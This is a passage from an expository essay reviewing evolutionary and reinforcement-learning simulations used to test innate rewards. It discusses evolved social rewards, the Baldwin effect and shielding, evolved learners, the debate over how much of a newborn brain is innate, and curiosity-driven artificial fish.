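The score of 400 in Harvest is what players get if they all pick as fast as they can. Players with the shared networks did about as well as players given an aversion to inequality that Edward Hughes and colleagues wrote by hand in 2018 for the same games.

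Evolution produced different rewards in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two units had almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards pleasant. In Harvest, both units had a strong influence, in opposite directions. They suggest that agents in this game needed a more complex reward to stop others from overpicking.

They also tried a version in which f contained the rewards that players expected to get soon. This version did worse and was less stable, probably because the reward was of little use until agents had learned to make good predictions. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward also relies on a learned predictor and might have the same problem early in life.

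### The agents also inherited their policies

Wang and colleagues state that these agents inherited the weights of the policy network "in a Lamarckian fashion". When the outer loop replaced an agent's policy network, the new copy kept everything learned by the agent it came from, so the agents didn't learn to cooperate from scratch under an evolved reward. The loop also evolved the learning rate and a setting that controls how randomly agents act. It therefore tuned the reward, the starting weights and part of the learning rule together.

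There is still good evidence that the reward mattered. Agents without a reward network copied each other's policies in the same way but scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. The copying also depended on each agent's own score, and time spent cleaning lowers that score. Matching cooperators with each other should have made cooperative policies more likely to spread, but without a reward network this had no effect either, probably because agents that inherited a habit of cleaning would soon unlearn it, since cleaning earned nothing.

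The comparison therefore shows that copying policies wasn't enough without the reward network. But it doesn't show whether five agents starting with random weights would learn to cooperate if they had the final reward from the start. The agents learned while their rewards were still changing, and an earlier version of the reward may have taught them something that the final version couldn't. The random pairing of policies with shared reward networks partly eases this concern, since a network that suited only one policy would have scored badly, but all the policies came from the same evolving population.

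Wang and colleagues don't report an experiment that freezes the final reward network, gives it to five random newborns and lets them learn without any copying, though it would be fairly simple to run. The newborns would plausibly cooperate, given the success of the hand-written aversion to inequality.

The result is also weak evidence about whether natural selection would favour such a reward in individuals, because players in the shared condition never meet anyone with a more selfish reward and the experimenters select directly for the group's success. When agents had their own reward networks and met at random, evolution mostly made the rewards selfish.

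### Newborns that inherit only a reward

Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya's simulations separate the reward from learned behaviour much better. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), they replaced the usual fitness score with births and deaths. Agents that keep their energy up live longer and have more children, who inherit their reward function.

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added predators. Each animal inherits four numbers, which set how rewarding it finds eating, moving, being near prey and being near predators. Every newborn starts with a random network instead of its parent's policy.

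In one run, the prey split into two lineages. One mostly found other prey rewarding and lived in larger groups. The other mostly found them unpleasant, was more often alone and turned away from predators more sharply. Inherited habits can't explain this difference because the animals inherited only the four numbers. The most likely cause is a difference in rewards, though surroundings may have contributed, since an animal's companions affect what it learns. The "social reward" is only a liking for company, and these animals had no way to help each other.

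These rewards, too, may suit a particular lifespan. A typical run had nearly 500 generations of prey in about 10 million steps, or roughly 21,000 steps per generation. The animals updated their policies every 1,024 steps, or about 20 times per generation. A reward that worked well only after thousands of updates would have had little chance to spread.

Researchers can use the same separation without simulating births. *Habitats* (2026), a more recent system for evolving rewards, trains a policy from scratch on each new reward.

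### Some reward or the proposed one

A successful search shows only that some reward in the searched family is enough to produce the behavior, and a particular proposal may not belong to that family. Wang and colleagues' network can reward an agent when other players succeed, which resembles one part of Sympathy Reward. But the network has no input for arousal and does not distinguish friends from enemies. Its success supports the general idea that an interest in how others are doing can sustain cooperation, but it is only weak evidence for Byrnes's circuit.

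A search can fail even when the family of rewards it covers contains one that works. In Cleanup, individual reward networks with random matching did no better than having no reward network. They had the same form, with 14 adjustable numbers, as the shared networks that succeeded, so a working reward was available, but selection on individual scores didn't lead to it.

The reward that evolves may also be one of several that would have worked. In Kanagawa and Doya's standard world, prey mostly evolved to dislike being near predators in some runs and to like it in others. When the researchers replaced the predators with pits, the animals evolved to dislike being near each other in every run. If a search in one of these worlds doesn't produce the proposed reward, that reward might still have been enough.

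An exhaustive search is more useful than an evolutionary one for testing a specific proposal because it scores every candidate. Anyone who thought that Singh and colleagues' agents needed a larger thirst penalty could look up how agents with that penalty did. An evolutionary search tries far fewer candidates and may discard a good one early because of bad luck. If the proposed reward isn't among those with reliable scores, the experimenter has to set that reward by hand and train new learners on it.

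## Experiments in which selection also tunes the learner

When an outer loop tunes only the reward, every generation has to learn its behaviour again. If the loop can also change the agents' starting weights or learning rule, later generations may be born with behaviour that their ancestors had to learn. The reward that taught this behaviour can then become faulty without visibly changing it, because the agents no longer depend on that reward.

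### How learned behaviour becomes inborn

Learning can affect which genes spread, even though it doesn't change an animal's own genes. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour are more likely to survive. If that behaviour stays useful for many generations, a mutation that makes part of it innate reduces how much its carrier has to learn, and such mutations can accumulate until the whole behaviour is innate. This influence of learning on evolution is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. When innate behaviour replaces learned behaviour, the process is called genetic assimilation.

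Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated the effect in 1987 with a very simple model. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes it in detail. Each individual is a network with 20 possible connections, and its genes mark each connection as present, absent or learnable. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible wirings works, and a network with one wrong connection is as useless as a network with 20.

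During its life, each network gets 1,000 attempts to find the good wiring by setting its learnable connections at random. Networks that succeed sooner have higher fitness. Offspring inherit the genes, including the "learnable" marks, but not the settings their parents found.

Suppose all of a network's fixed connections are correct. Its chance of success then depends on how many connections it still has to guess.

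| Learnable connections | Average guesses needed | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

Without learning, selection cannot favor one network over another until one gets all 20 connections right by chance. With learning, each additional correct connection improves a network's chances of finding the full solution, so selection can accumulate correct connections gradually. In the simulations, only evolution with learning produced networks with all 20 connections correctly fixed at birth.

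The table also shows why assimilation can stall. Cutting the number of learnable connections from ten to five makes success almost certain, but cutting it from five to none saves only about 31 guesses out of 1,000. Mitchell and Forrest likewise argue more generally that there is little pressure to make a behaviour innate if it is too easy to learn.

Hinton and Nowlan's networks have no drives; they just stop guessing when they find the right answer. To study how assimilation affects an innate reward, researchers needed agents that inherit a reward and a behaviour separately.

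### Ackley and Littman's two networks

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, built agents that live on a grid with walls, plants to eat, trees to hide in, and carnivores that hunt the agents. Each agent has two neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the agent senses and outputs a number for how good the agent's situation is. The action network takes in the same information and outputs one of four directions to move in.

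The genome specifies both networks, but treats them differently. The weights of the evaluation network stay fixed for life, so this network is an innate reward specification. The genome sets only the starting weights of the action network, which learning then changes. After each move, the agent compares its new evaluation with the previous one:

reinforcement = evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

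If the agent's evaluation rises after a move, the agent becomes more likely to repeat that move in similar situations, and if it falls, less likely. For example, an agent whose evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when it steps towards a plant receives a reward of +0.2. Yoshida and Man's homeostatic reward is similar because it is also based on changes in the agent's condition.

An agent that eats enough can reproduce, either by copying its genome with mutations or by mixing it with a neighbour's. An agent that starves or gets caught dies. The experimenters didn't give the agents a fitness score.

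Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one or neither, measuring roughly how long each population lasted before it died out. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations that could do both lasted longest, those that could only learn lasted almost as long, and those that could only evolve died out far sooner.

The original work didn't report the learning rates or any statistical tests. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the world with published code and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

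| What the agents had | Average survival of the population, in steps | Populations still alive at step 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

The top of the ranking matches Ackley and Littman's original. Adding evolution to learning improved the result by only about 6%, and evolution without learning did slightly worse than random movement. But 2,000 steps may be too few for selection to achieve much, and are certainly too few to reproduce what Ackley and Littman saw in their longest runs.

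It is a little odd that the learning-only populations outlived those with fixed random networks by about 110 steps, because the learning-only agents inherited nothing, so their evaluation networks were presumably random too. Perhaps even a meaningless reward helps by stopping an agent from repeating the same useless move. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents also did surprisingly well with untrained decoders. So the fact that agents do better with learning than without it doesn't show that their innate reward is good.

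The form of the learner also mattered. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, populations that could learn but not evolve lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the neural populations that could do both.

### Drives that stop mattering

Ackley and Littman looked for genetic assimilation by checking which genes varied between agents. A gene that matters for survival stays fairly uniform across the population because agents with harmful versions die, while genes that don't matter accumulate mutations and come to differ between agents.

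Early on, the genes that made the evaluation network treat nearby food as good were fairly uniform, while the genes that set the starting weights for approaching food varied more. The agents had to learn to approach food, which they could do only if they found it rewarding. Later the pattern reversed, as the agents inherited the habit of approaching food and the genes for liking it began to vary.

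This is good but indirect evidence that the habit became innate. Mitchell and Forrest noted in 1993 that nobody had completely analysed the effect or measured its strength.

An experimenter trying to read a reward specification out of these evolved agents would have got different results at different points in the run. Early on, the evaluation networks clearly rated food as good. Later, the agents approached food at least as reliably, but their evaluation networks varied in whether they rated it as good.

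### Shielding

Once an inherited habit has replaced a drive, the drive can become wrong as well as weak. In one long-lived population, Ackley and Littman found that the agents' inherited actions worked well, although their evaluation network would have taught them the wrong thing. They called this shielding because the good actions protected the faulty evaluation from selection.

Shielding may not last, because a faulty evaluation network keeps sending reinforcement that should gradually undo the good habit. For example, an agent's evaluation network might rate being near a carnivore as good while its inherited action network makes it flee 99% of the time. Learning then makes fleeing slightly less likely each time the agent flees, and approaching more likely each time it approaches and survives.

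With a standard learning rule, a reinforcement of plus or minus 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, the agent would need about 1,100 encounters before it fled only half the time. An agent that inherited only a 90% tendency to flee would need about 130. The stronger habit lasts much longer because the agent almost never approaches a carnivore and so rarely receives the reward for approaching. If agents meet only 50 carnivores in a lifetime, the faulty evaluation does them very little harm, and selection has almost no chance of removing it.

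These agents run from carnivores even though their reward specification rewards approaching them. Someone who watched them would wrongly conclude that they had an innate fear of carnivores. Watching them learn wouldn't help much, since their behaviour would hardly change over a normal lifetime. The mistake would become obvious only if someone gave the same evaluation network to newborns with random action networks, because those newborns would learn to walk up to carnivores.

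The same could happen with a social drive. Suppose simulated agents evolve to bring food to hungry companions, and a researcher copies their evaluation network into a new learner, hoping to make it kind. If the original agents inherited the habit of sharing, their evaluation network might rate a companion's hunger as neutral or even good. The new learner would then get that evaluation network without the sharing habit that had made it harmless.

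A faulty drive can also harm the original agents if they live longer than their ancestors did. In the carnivore example, an agent that lived through thousands of encounters would eventually learn to approach carnivores. If researchers evolve agents in short simulations and then run the best ones for much longer, some will probably perform worse as they age.

### Learning without the reward

Selection can also change what an agent learns a behaviour from without making the behaviour innate. In *Breaching the Bottleneck* (Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024), agents evolved from learning with reward to learning without it.

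Each agent has ten steps to reach a target one unit away on a flat plane. It sees the target, but its view is rotated by an unknown angle, so a target that appears straight ahead might really be to the left. The angle stays the same for the agent's life of 50 trials, while the target moves between trials. At the end of each trial, the agent receives a reward of 1 − d, where d is its remaining distance from the target. Standing still earns 0 and reaching the target earns 1.

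No inherited rule for turning what the agent sees into movement can work for every angle, so each agent has to learn. It can change its weights through a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses the reward, and through neuromodulation, in which activity in one part of the network changes the connections in another. The neuromodulation never receives the reward, but it can use the target's current and previous positions and the agent's last movement, which are enough to work out the angle. For example, if the agent moves north and the target appears to shift left, the shift gives information about how the agent's view is rotated.

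The outer loop could change the starting weights, the architecture, the neuromodulation and how strongly the agent learned from reward. It ran for 1,500 generations of 100 agents and tested each agent on 64 angles. Fitness was the average reward over all 50 trials, so slow learners scored lower.

In the run that Arnold and colleagues analysed most closely, learning from reward appeared in generation 3. By generation 5 neuromodulation was helping, and around generation 10 it began to work by itself. After about generation 100 the reward contributed almost nothing, and by the end of the run the agent's reward-based learning rate was zero. All five runs followed a similar course.

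| Agent | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learner, not evolved | Needs over 3,000 trials to do well |
| Evolved, learning only from reward | About 0.7 after 50 trials |
| Evolved, with neuromodulation controlled by a single number | About 0.75 after 50 trials |
| Evolved, with unrestricted neuromodulation | Over 0.9 after 5 trials |
| Evolved, with neuromodulation but no learning from reward | Evolution made no progress |

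The best agents learned more than 300 times faster than the standard learner. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to the agent's senses, which provide much more information about what went wrong than a single reward number does. An agent can use that information only if it already has some idea of what it is trying to learn, which these agents got from evolution.

The final row of the table suggests that the reward was necessary at first. Networks that learned well without reward were in the search space, but evolution didn't find them unless the agents could first learn from reward.

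An agent that is incompetent at birth and improves with experience may not be learning from its reward, which complicates using such improvement as a test for innate rewards. These evolved agents improved with experience, but the reward played no part. Removing it from a final agent changed nothing, even when the agent had to learn a new angle. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, by contrast, an ordinary agent stopped helping soon after its caregiver left.

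The outer loop still used the reward as its fitness score, so the agents' success depended on it through the selection of their ancestors, even though the agents themselves did not learn from it.

It is unclear how far the result generalises. Arnold and colleagues withheld the reward from the neuromodulation to make the results easier to analyse. With access to the reward, the neuromodulation might have evolved to keep using it. The researchers also report success on a three-dimensional version of the task, but finding a target is much simpler than working out what a companion needs.

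### Inheriting what the parents learned

Arnold and colleagues also gave evolution help that natural selection doesn't get. Half of the mutations to an agent's ordinary starting weights moved them towards the average of the weights its parent had learned. In half of the mutations to the neuromodulation weights, an optimiser adjusted the neuromodulation so that it would reproduce what the parent had learned, but without using the reward.

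The first kind of guidance probably can't explain the result, because the parent had learned a different set of weights for each of 64 angles and the average of those weights can't suit every angle. The second kind is more important because it directly converts what the parent learned from reward into a learning rule that doesn't need reward. Random mutation alone might have taken far longer to find such a rule, or failed. This guidance may also help explain why evolution failed when agents couldn't learn from reward, since their parents then had nothing useful to pass on. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that guided mutations are biologically implausible.

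Passing learned traits directly to offspring is called Lamarckian inheritance, and it is common in machine learning. In population-based training, many agents learn at the same time, and the system regularly replaces the weights of weak agents with copies of the weights of strong ones. In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used this method to train agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Each agent learned from its own internal reward for events in the game, such as picking up a flag. When the system replaced an agent, it copied the stronger agent's learned weights, internal reward and learning settings, then slightly altered the reward and settings.

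Copying policies between agents is a sensible way to train good players, because training doesn't restart from random weights whenever a reward changes. But it makes the result hard to interpret as a test of the reward. If a policy passes through 25 agents that each train for four million steps, the last agent benefits from 100 million steps of learning, 96 million of which happened in other agents and possibly under other rewards. Wang and colleagues' experiment with evolved social rewards has this problem, because its agents also copied each other's policies.

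Weight copying can hide the reward's role more quickly than the Baldwin effect can. Under the Baldwin effect, a learned behaviour becomes innate only if suitable mutations appear and spread, which may take many generations. With weight copying, once an agent has learned a behaviour, its next copy can have it from "birth".

### Fast learners that look like beginners

Evolution can improve a learner without passing on learned weights or making newborns more competent. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) trained every network in each generation, selected those that performed best after training, and bred from the weights those networks had before training, so offspring could not inherit anything their parents had learned.

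In one task, networks learned which attributes belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly. Each network trained for 100 passes through the data before selection. After 4,000 generations, newborn networks were no better at the task than those in the first generation. But when Midler and Vazquez trained networks further, an evolved network needed 148 passes to master the task, while networks with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 on average.

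They also evolved networks to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 steps. At birth, the evolved network kept the pole up for about 5 steps, compared with about 7 for an untrained one. Yet in randomly chosen situations, the evolved network's choices between left and right agreed with those of successful networks more often than chance would predict.

The figure of 148 was the same in every repeat, which suggests that all the repeats started from the same evolved network, so it is hard to know how often evolution would do this well. The journal *eLife*, which published the preprint, assessed the evidence as incomplete. In the canary task, the networks learned from correct answers, not from reward.

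Still, a network that looks like a beginner can have inherited a large advantage in learning. Suppose an experimenter gives a social reward to newborns from a population that evolved among helpful agents. These newborns might learn to help during a short test, even if random newborns with the same reward would not. Someone who tested only the evolved agents would then overestimate the reward's effect.

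### When evolution leaves the work to learning

Genetic assimilation doesn't always happen, and sometimes evolution makes individuals depend more on learning. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (Le, 2026) found this in genetic programming, a method that evolves formulas or small computer programs. The study's task was to predict a number, and the study involved no agents or social behaviour.

Each evolved program turns the input data into a single number, and a separate learner uses that number to make the prediction. The system fits the learner from scratch for every program in every generation and then discards the result, so programs can't inherit what the learner learned. Le compared each program's accuracy alone with its accuracy when combined with the learner.

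One task shows how a program and a learner can divide the work. Each input is +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first four. A program working alone has to multiply them. If a flexible learner is attached, the program can add them instead, and the learner can learn that sums of −4, 0 and 4 mean +1 while sums of −2 and 2 mean −1. A linear learner can't do this, so the program still has to multiply.

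Programs solved this task in 2 of 30 runs without a learner, in 14 with a straight-line learner, and in all 30 with a random forest, a flexible learner made of many decision trees. With the random forest, the combined accuracy of the best program and its learner rose from 71% to 100% over 100 generations, while the program's accuracy alone fell from 71% to 39%, which is worse than guessing.

Le tested 63 combinations of problem and learner. The programs came to do the learner's job themselves in only four, and three of those had no learner attached, so inborn and learned performance were the same by definition. In 44 combinations, the contribution of learning grew over the generations.

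The likely reason is that learning did not reduce fitness. Le's system scored only the final prediction, so a program lost no fitness by relying mostly on the learner. In contrast, Hinton and Nowlan's networks lost fitness with every wrong guess, and Arnold and colleagues' agents lost reward in every trial they spent learning. Midler and Vazquez, like Le, scored their networks only after training, and their networks didn't evolve to be competent at birth either. These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Lange and Sprekeler's theory of when selection favours inborn behaviour.

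Le also uses the word "shielding", but in Giles Mayley's sense, in which learning protects poor genes from selection by making up for them. Ackley and Littman use it to mean that good inherited behaviour protects a poor evaluation. Both can happen in the same population, for instance if learning compensates for bad foraging habits while an inborn fear of carnivores hides a faulty evaluation of them.

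Leaving the learning period out of the score reduces the pressure for inborn behaviour, but it wouldn't prevent the kind of hidden preparation Midler and Vazquez found. It also wouldn't force the agents to learn from the reward rather than from something else.

### Agents with no reward at all

The agents at the far end of the range don't learn during their lives. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), Harvard's Kempner Institute describes a study led by Aaron Walsman, with Joseph Bejjani as first author, in which small neural networks change only through mutation, with no reward or other learning signal. Agents that gather enough food and water reproduce, and their offspring inherit slightly altered networks.

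One world was a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares with 10,000 agents, where food and water were far apart. Agents with a built-in compass evolved to make long trips from the ocean onto land and back. In other experiments, whether agents evolved to attack rivals for the resources on a square depended on how good their senses were. Larger worlds gave more consistent results, while in small ones a useful behaviour might appear and then vanish because of chance events early on.

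The agent needs water to survive, but nothing in its program makes water rewarding. Its walk back to the ocean comes entirely from inherited weights that respond to what it senses, though an observer might naturally call it thirsty or say that it finds water rewarding.

Unlike Walsman's agents, Kanagawa and Doya's simulated animals inherit a reward and have to learn everything else. If both kinds of agent evolved to stay close to their companions, someone watching might not be able to tell them apart. But only Kanagawa and Doya's animals would have an inherited reward for company, and removing it at birth would change what they learned.

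## Animals and simulated animals raised in the same conditions

Real animals fall somewhere between Walsman's agents and Kanagawa and Doya's in how much of their behaviour they inherit, and researchers disagree about where. An agent with random starting weights is a reasonable model of a human newborn if the newborn's brain is nearly blank apart from its innate rewards. But if evolution has also shaped much of the rest of the brain, such an agent could have exactly the right reward and still not develop human-like behaviour.

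### How much a newborn brain already contains

Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, counting the cortex and striatum (about 80%) and the cerebellum (about another 10%). In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he expects minor exceptions. The first version of the essay also counted the pallidum, a structure in the forebrain, but he now thinks parts of it are more like an extension of the brainstem.

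One of Byrnes's arguments concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. An adult's cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, so Byrnes doubts that it specifies which granule cell connects to which nearby input, and he thinks the fine wiring is probably random. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the equivalent wiring. If the signals arrive randomly mixed, whatever receives them has to learn what they mean.

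This is a fairly strong argument for the parts of the brain that have such cells, including the cerebellum and many, but not all, areas of the cortex. But Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from having assumed the hypothesis for years while trying to explain facts about psychology and neuroscience. He keeps finding explanations that satisfy him, though other people can't easily check this kind of evidence.

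Newborn behaviour is more direct evidence, since Byrnes's hypothesis implies that anything useful a newborn does without learning comes from outside the Learning Subsystem. But it is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, since babies also do this in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Even if babies really have an ability, they may have learned it, because a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds.

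*Biological motion stimuli are attractive to medaka fish* describes a cleaner case, in which Vallortigara and colleagues found that chicks hatched and kept in darkness preferred displays that moved like living things. The chicks can't have learned this preference by watching other animals. Simion and colleagues found a similar preference in two-day-old human babies. Neither result shows which part of the brain is responsible, and Byrnes's hypothesis allows for such a preference as long as it comes from the brainstem.

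### The case for instinct

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives the genome a much larger role, arguing that most animal behaviour doesn't come from clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

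Zador makes an evolutionary argument similar to Lange and Sprekeler's, that learning is worth the delay only if it eventually leads to better performance, for instance because each animal has to find out where the fruit grows in its own forest.

The genome can't contain a complete wiring diagram of the brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, and specifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. The full diagram would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly half a million times what the genome can hold. Zador concludes that the genome contains compact rules for wiring a brain, and he calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck".

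Byrnes and Zador both start from the fact that the genome, at a gigabyte, is far too small to list every connection in the brain. Byrnes infers that much of the fine wiring is random and has to become useful through learning, while Zador infers that evolution has found short rules that produce working circuits. The genome's size can't settle the matter, because a gigabyte is still enough to describe a great many instincts. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues have since used artificial networks to study how a simple genome could specify circuits that work with minimal learning (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024).

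Byrnes mainly objects that Zador's essay treats the brain as a single unit and never considers that the cortex might differ radically from the brainstem. This seems fair, since many of Zador's examples could come from the brainstem. The deer mice are also ambiguous because a mouse might inherit the digging movements, or it might inherit a liking for long tunnels and learn how to make them, like Byrnes's imaginary songbird. Fostering rules out the possibility that the mice learned from their parents, but they could still have learned from an innate reward.

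Zador and Byrnes also agree more than their slogans suggest. Zador notes that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, but each still has to learn individual faces. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes likewise suggests that the human brainstem forces a baby's attention onto faces and speech. They differ over whether the cortex itself starts with useful content.

So even if Byrnes is right, an agent with random weights and a handwritten reward is an incomplete model of a baby. It would also need handwritten versions of the brainstem's innate responses, such as turning towards faces. If Zador is right that the cortex has useful innate structure as well, the agent shouldn't start with random weights at all.

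### Letting selection choose

Engineers normally start neural networks from random weights and train them on huge amounts of data. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, objects that this assumes the empiricist view, that knowledge comes mainly from experience, instead of testing it against the nativist view, that much of it is innate. Grimmer proposes nesting lifetime learning inside simulated evolution, so that selection can favour either innate knowledge or learning from experience.

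His example is a species of bird whose young have to identify predators. A bird's genes set both its starting weights and its learning rule, and each mistake carries a small probability of death, ε. If fₙ is the chance of misidentifying the nth predator, then

log fitness = Σ log(1 − ε fₙ)

The sum covers the whole of childhood, so a slow learner's early mistakes lower its chance of surviving even if it ends up as skilled as a fast one. With ε = 1%, a bird that makes 10 mistakes before adulthood has a 90% chance of surviving, while one that makes 50 has a 61% chance.

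Grimmer proves that, when mutations are small, a lineage of such birds climbs the slope of this fitness measure, with some random noise. He then splits the slope into how much a genetic change helps by altering the starting weights and how much it helps by altering the learning rule. If a better starting network would prevent more deaths than a better learning rule, selection mostly improves the starting network, which would be a nativist result. It would be an empiricist result if selection instead produced a general improvement to the learning rule.

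The method allows both outcomes, but, as in Lange and Sprekeler's model, which one occurs depends on the world the experimenter builds, including how harmful early mistakes are. Finding out which outcome occurred in humans would require knowing a lot about the childhoods of human ancestors. His paper is also a derivation, not an experiment that shows which kind of adaptation prevails.

Another limitation for testing innate rewards is that Grimmer divides what a bird inherits into starting weights and a learning rule. An innate reward would presumably count as part of the learning rule, so the split would not distinguish a bird that inherited a new drive from one that inherited a better way of learning.

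### Fish in a white cup

In controlled-rearing studies, researchers raise newborn animals in surroundings so simple that the researchers know nearly everything the animals have experienced. They then raise artificial agents in a virtual copy of those surroundings and give the animals and agents the same test. If an animal and an agent have had the same experiences but behave differently, the difference must come from their bodies or from what they started with.

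Justin Wood's group at Indiana University used this method to study how fish come to prefer certain companions. They copied an experiment from the University of Texas at Austin's *Zebrafish choose adult companions based on experience as juveniles* (2004), by Raymond Engeszer, Michael Ryan and David Parichy. The experiment used two kinds of zebrafish, one striped and the other a pale mutant without stripes. Engeszer put about 40 young fish of each kind in separate tanks and gave each fish three companions, either of its own kind or of the other.

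When the fish matured, he placed each in the middle of a tank with four striped fish at one end and four pale fish at the other. Plastic dividers blocked chemical signals and sounds. The fish preferred the kind they had grown up with, whatever they looked like themselves. On average, they spent about 62% of the time near the familiar kind, though at least one spent 595 of 600 seconds there.

McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, raised artificial fish in a similar way. Each fish saw through a forward-facing camera with 64 × 64 pixels. A visual encoder, a small two-layer convolutional network, turned each image into a shorter list of features. The fish could swim forward or stay still, and turn left or right by about two degrees at a time. The fish's weights started out random, but its convolutional encoder had a built-in assumption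 that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

The fish received no reward for being near other fish. Their only reward was for curiosity, which works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the next one into features.
2. One network tries to work out from both sets of features which action the fish took. This trains the encoder to keep features that are relevant to the fish's own actions.
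3. Another network tries to predict the next features from the current ones and the action.
4. The fish's reward is the size of the error in that prediction.

A blank wall is easy to predict, so swimming towards it soon stops being rewarding. Another fish might turn either way.

McGraw and colleagues raised four orange fish in one white virtual cup and four blue fish in another, for a million steps each. They then froze the weights and tested each fish 1,000 times between a group of orange fish and a group of blue fish. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, compared with 50% by chance. Five fish spent more than 90% of their time there, and the other three spent 55% to 63%.

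In a second test, the researchers put all eight fish in one tank to see whether they would separate by colour. They did, and every fish stayed closer on average to fish of its own colour.

The artificial fish lived only with fish of their own colour, whereas Engeszer also raised fish with companions of the other kind to rule out an inherited preference for one's own appearance. This control was less necessary in the artificial study, because nothing in the program linked a fish's colour to its starting weights.

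A larger concern is that only eight fish took part, from two cups. Thousands of trials measure each fish's preferences precisely but don't show how often this kind of upbringing produces such preferences.

### From pairs to shoals

In the group's next study, *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) tried four curiosity-type rewards, which differ in what the fish has to predict or compare. They also copied a second experiment, in which Robert Hinz and Gonzalo de Polavieja had measured how zebrafish begin to swim in groups as they grow.

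Hinz and de Polavieja described the behaviour of real fish with a simple rule. If a fish has N₁ others on one side and N₂ on the other, it turns towards the first side with probability

p × N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × ½

Here p is the share of time the fish spends responding to others. During that time it turns towards one of them at random. The rest of the time, it is equally likely to turn left or right. In real zebrafish, p rose from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with two fish on its left and one on its right therefore turns left about 59% of the time.

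McGraw and colleagues raised 20 artificial fish together for two million steps and saved their weights at 20 points. The fish moved at random at first and gradually came to swim together under all four rewards, but their behavior didn't exactly match that of real fish.

| Measure | Real zebrafish | Artificial fish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attraction, p, at the end of development | 0.54 | At least 0.54 |
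| Usual position of companions | In front, behind or alongside | Mostly in front or behind |
| Response to three fish on one side, compared with one | Equally likely to turn towards them | More likely to turn towards three |
| Time near the familiar colour | About 62% | Nearly all of it, for most fish |

The difference in position probably comes from the body, since a zebrafish has an eye on each side of its head and the artificial fish had one camera at the front. Under Hinz and de Polavieja's rule, three fish on one side attract no more strongly than one, because N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) is 1 in both cases. The artificial fish were drawn more strongly to three, so they followed a somewhat different rule, closer to one that fits sticklebacks. McGraw and colleagues suspect that their fish were too sociable because they had no other rewards, such as food or warmth.

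Two further tests show that the colour preference depended on both the curiosity reward and the companions. Fish generally didn't develop the preference when the researchers cut the strength of the reward from 1.0 to 0.001. Fish raised alone with the full reward showed little or no preference.

Byrnes worries that an agent driven only by curiosity would lack direction and might spend its time studying the shapes of clouds. A white cup has no such distractions, but McGraw and colleagues also raised fish in a virtual ocean with textured sand, drifting particles and rippling light, and these fish still formed groups. This suggests that other fish can hold a curious agent's attention even when there are other things to look at, although sand and particles may not be very distracting.

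### Why curious fish like familiar company

The fish came to prefer the familiar even though they were rewarded for surprise. According to McGraw and colleagues, the fish learned to follow their companions because these were the least predictable things in the cup. The researchers then stopped the learning, and the fish kept following whatever looked like their old companions.

The preference therefore depends on when learning stops. The 2023 paper predicts that if the fish had kept learning, they would have kept looking for new surprises and probably would not have preferred their own group. Freezing the weights is reasonable because many animals have early learning periods that later close, but it is a design choice that affects the result. The fish received no reward during the test, and their preference was a habit learned from the earlier reward.

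None of this required a social drive. If an agent rewarded for company joins a group, that doesn't show the reward was needed, because curiosity might have had the same effect. To test that, the agent has to be compared with one that has everything except the proposed drive. Yoshida and Man made this comparison with their uncoupled agents, which hardly ever fed their partners, so the case for the drive is stronger in their study.

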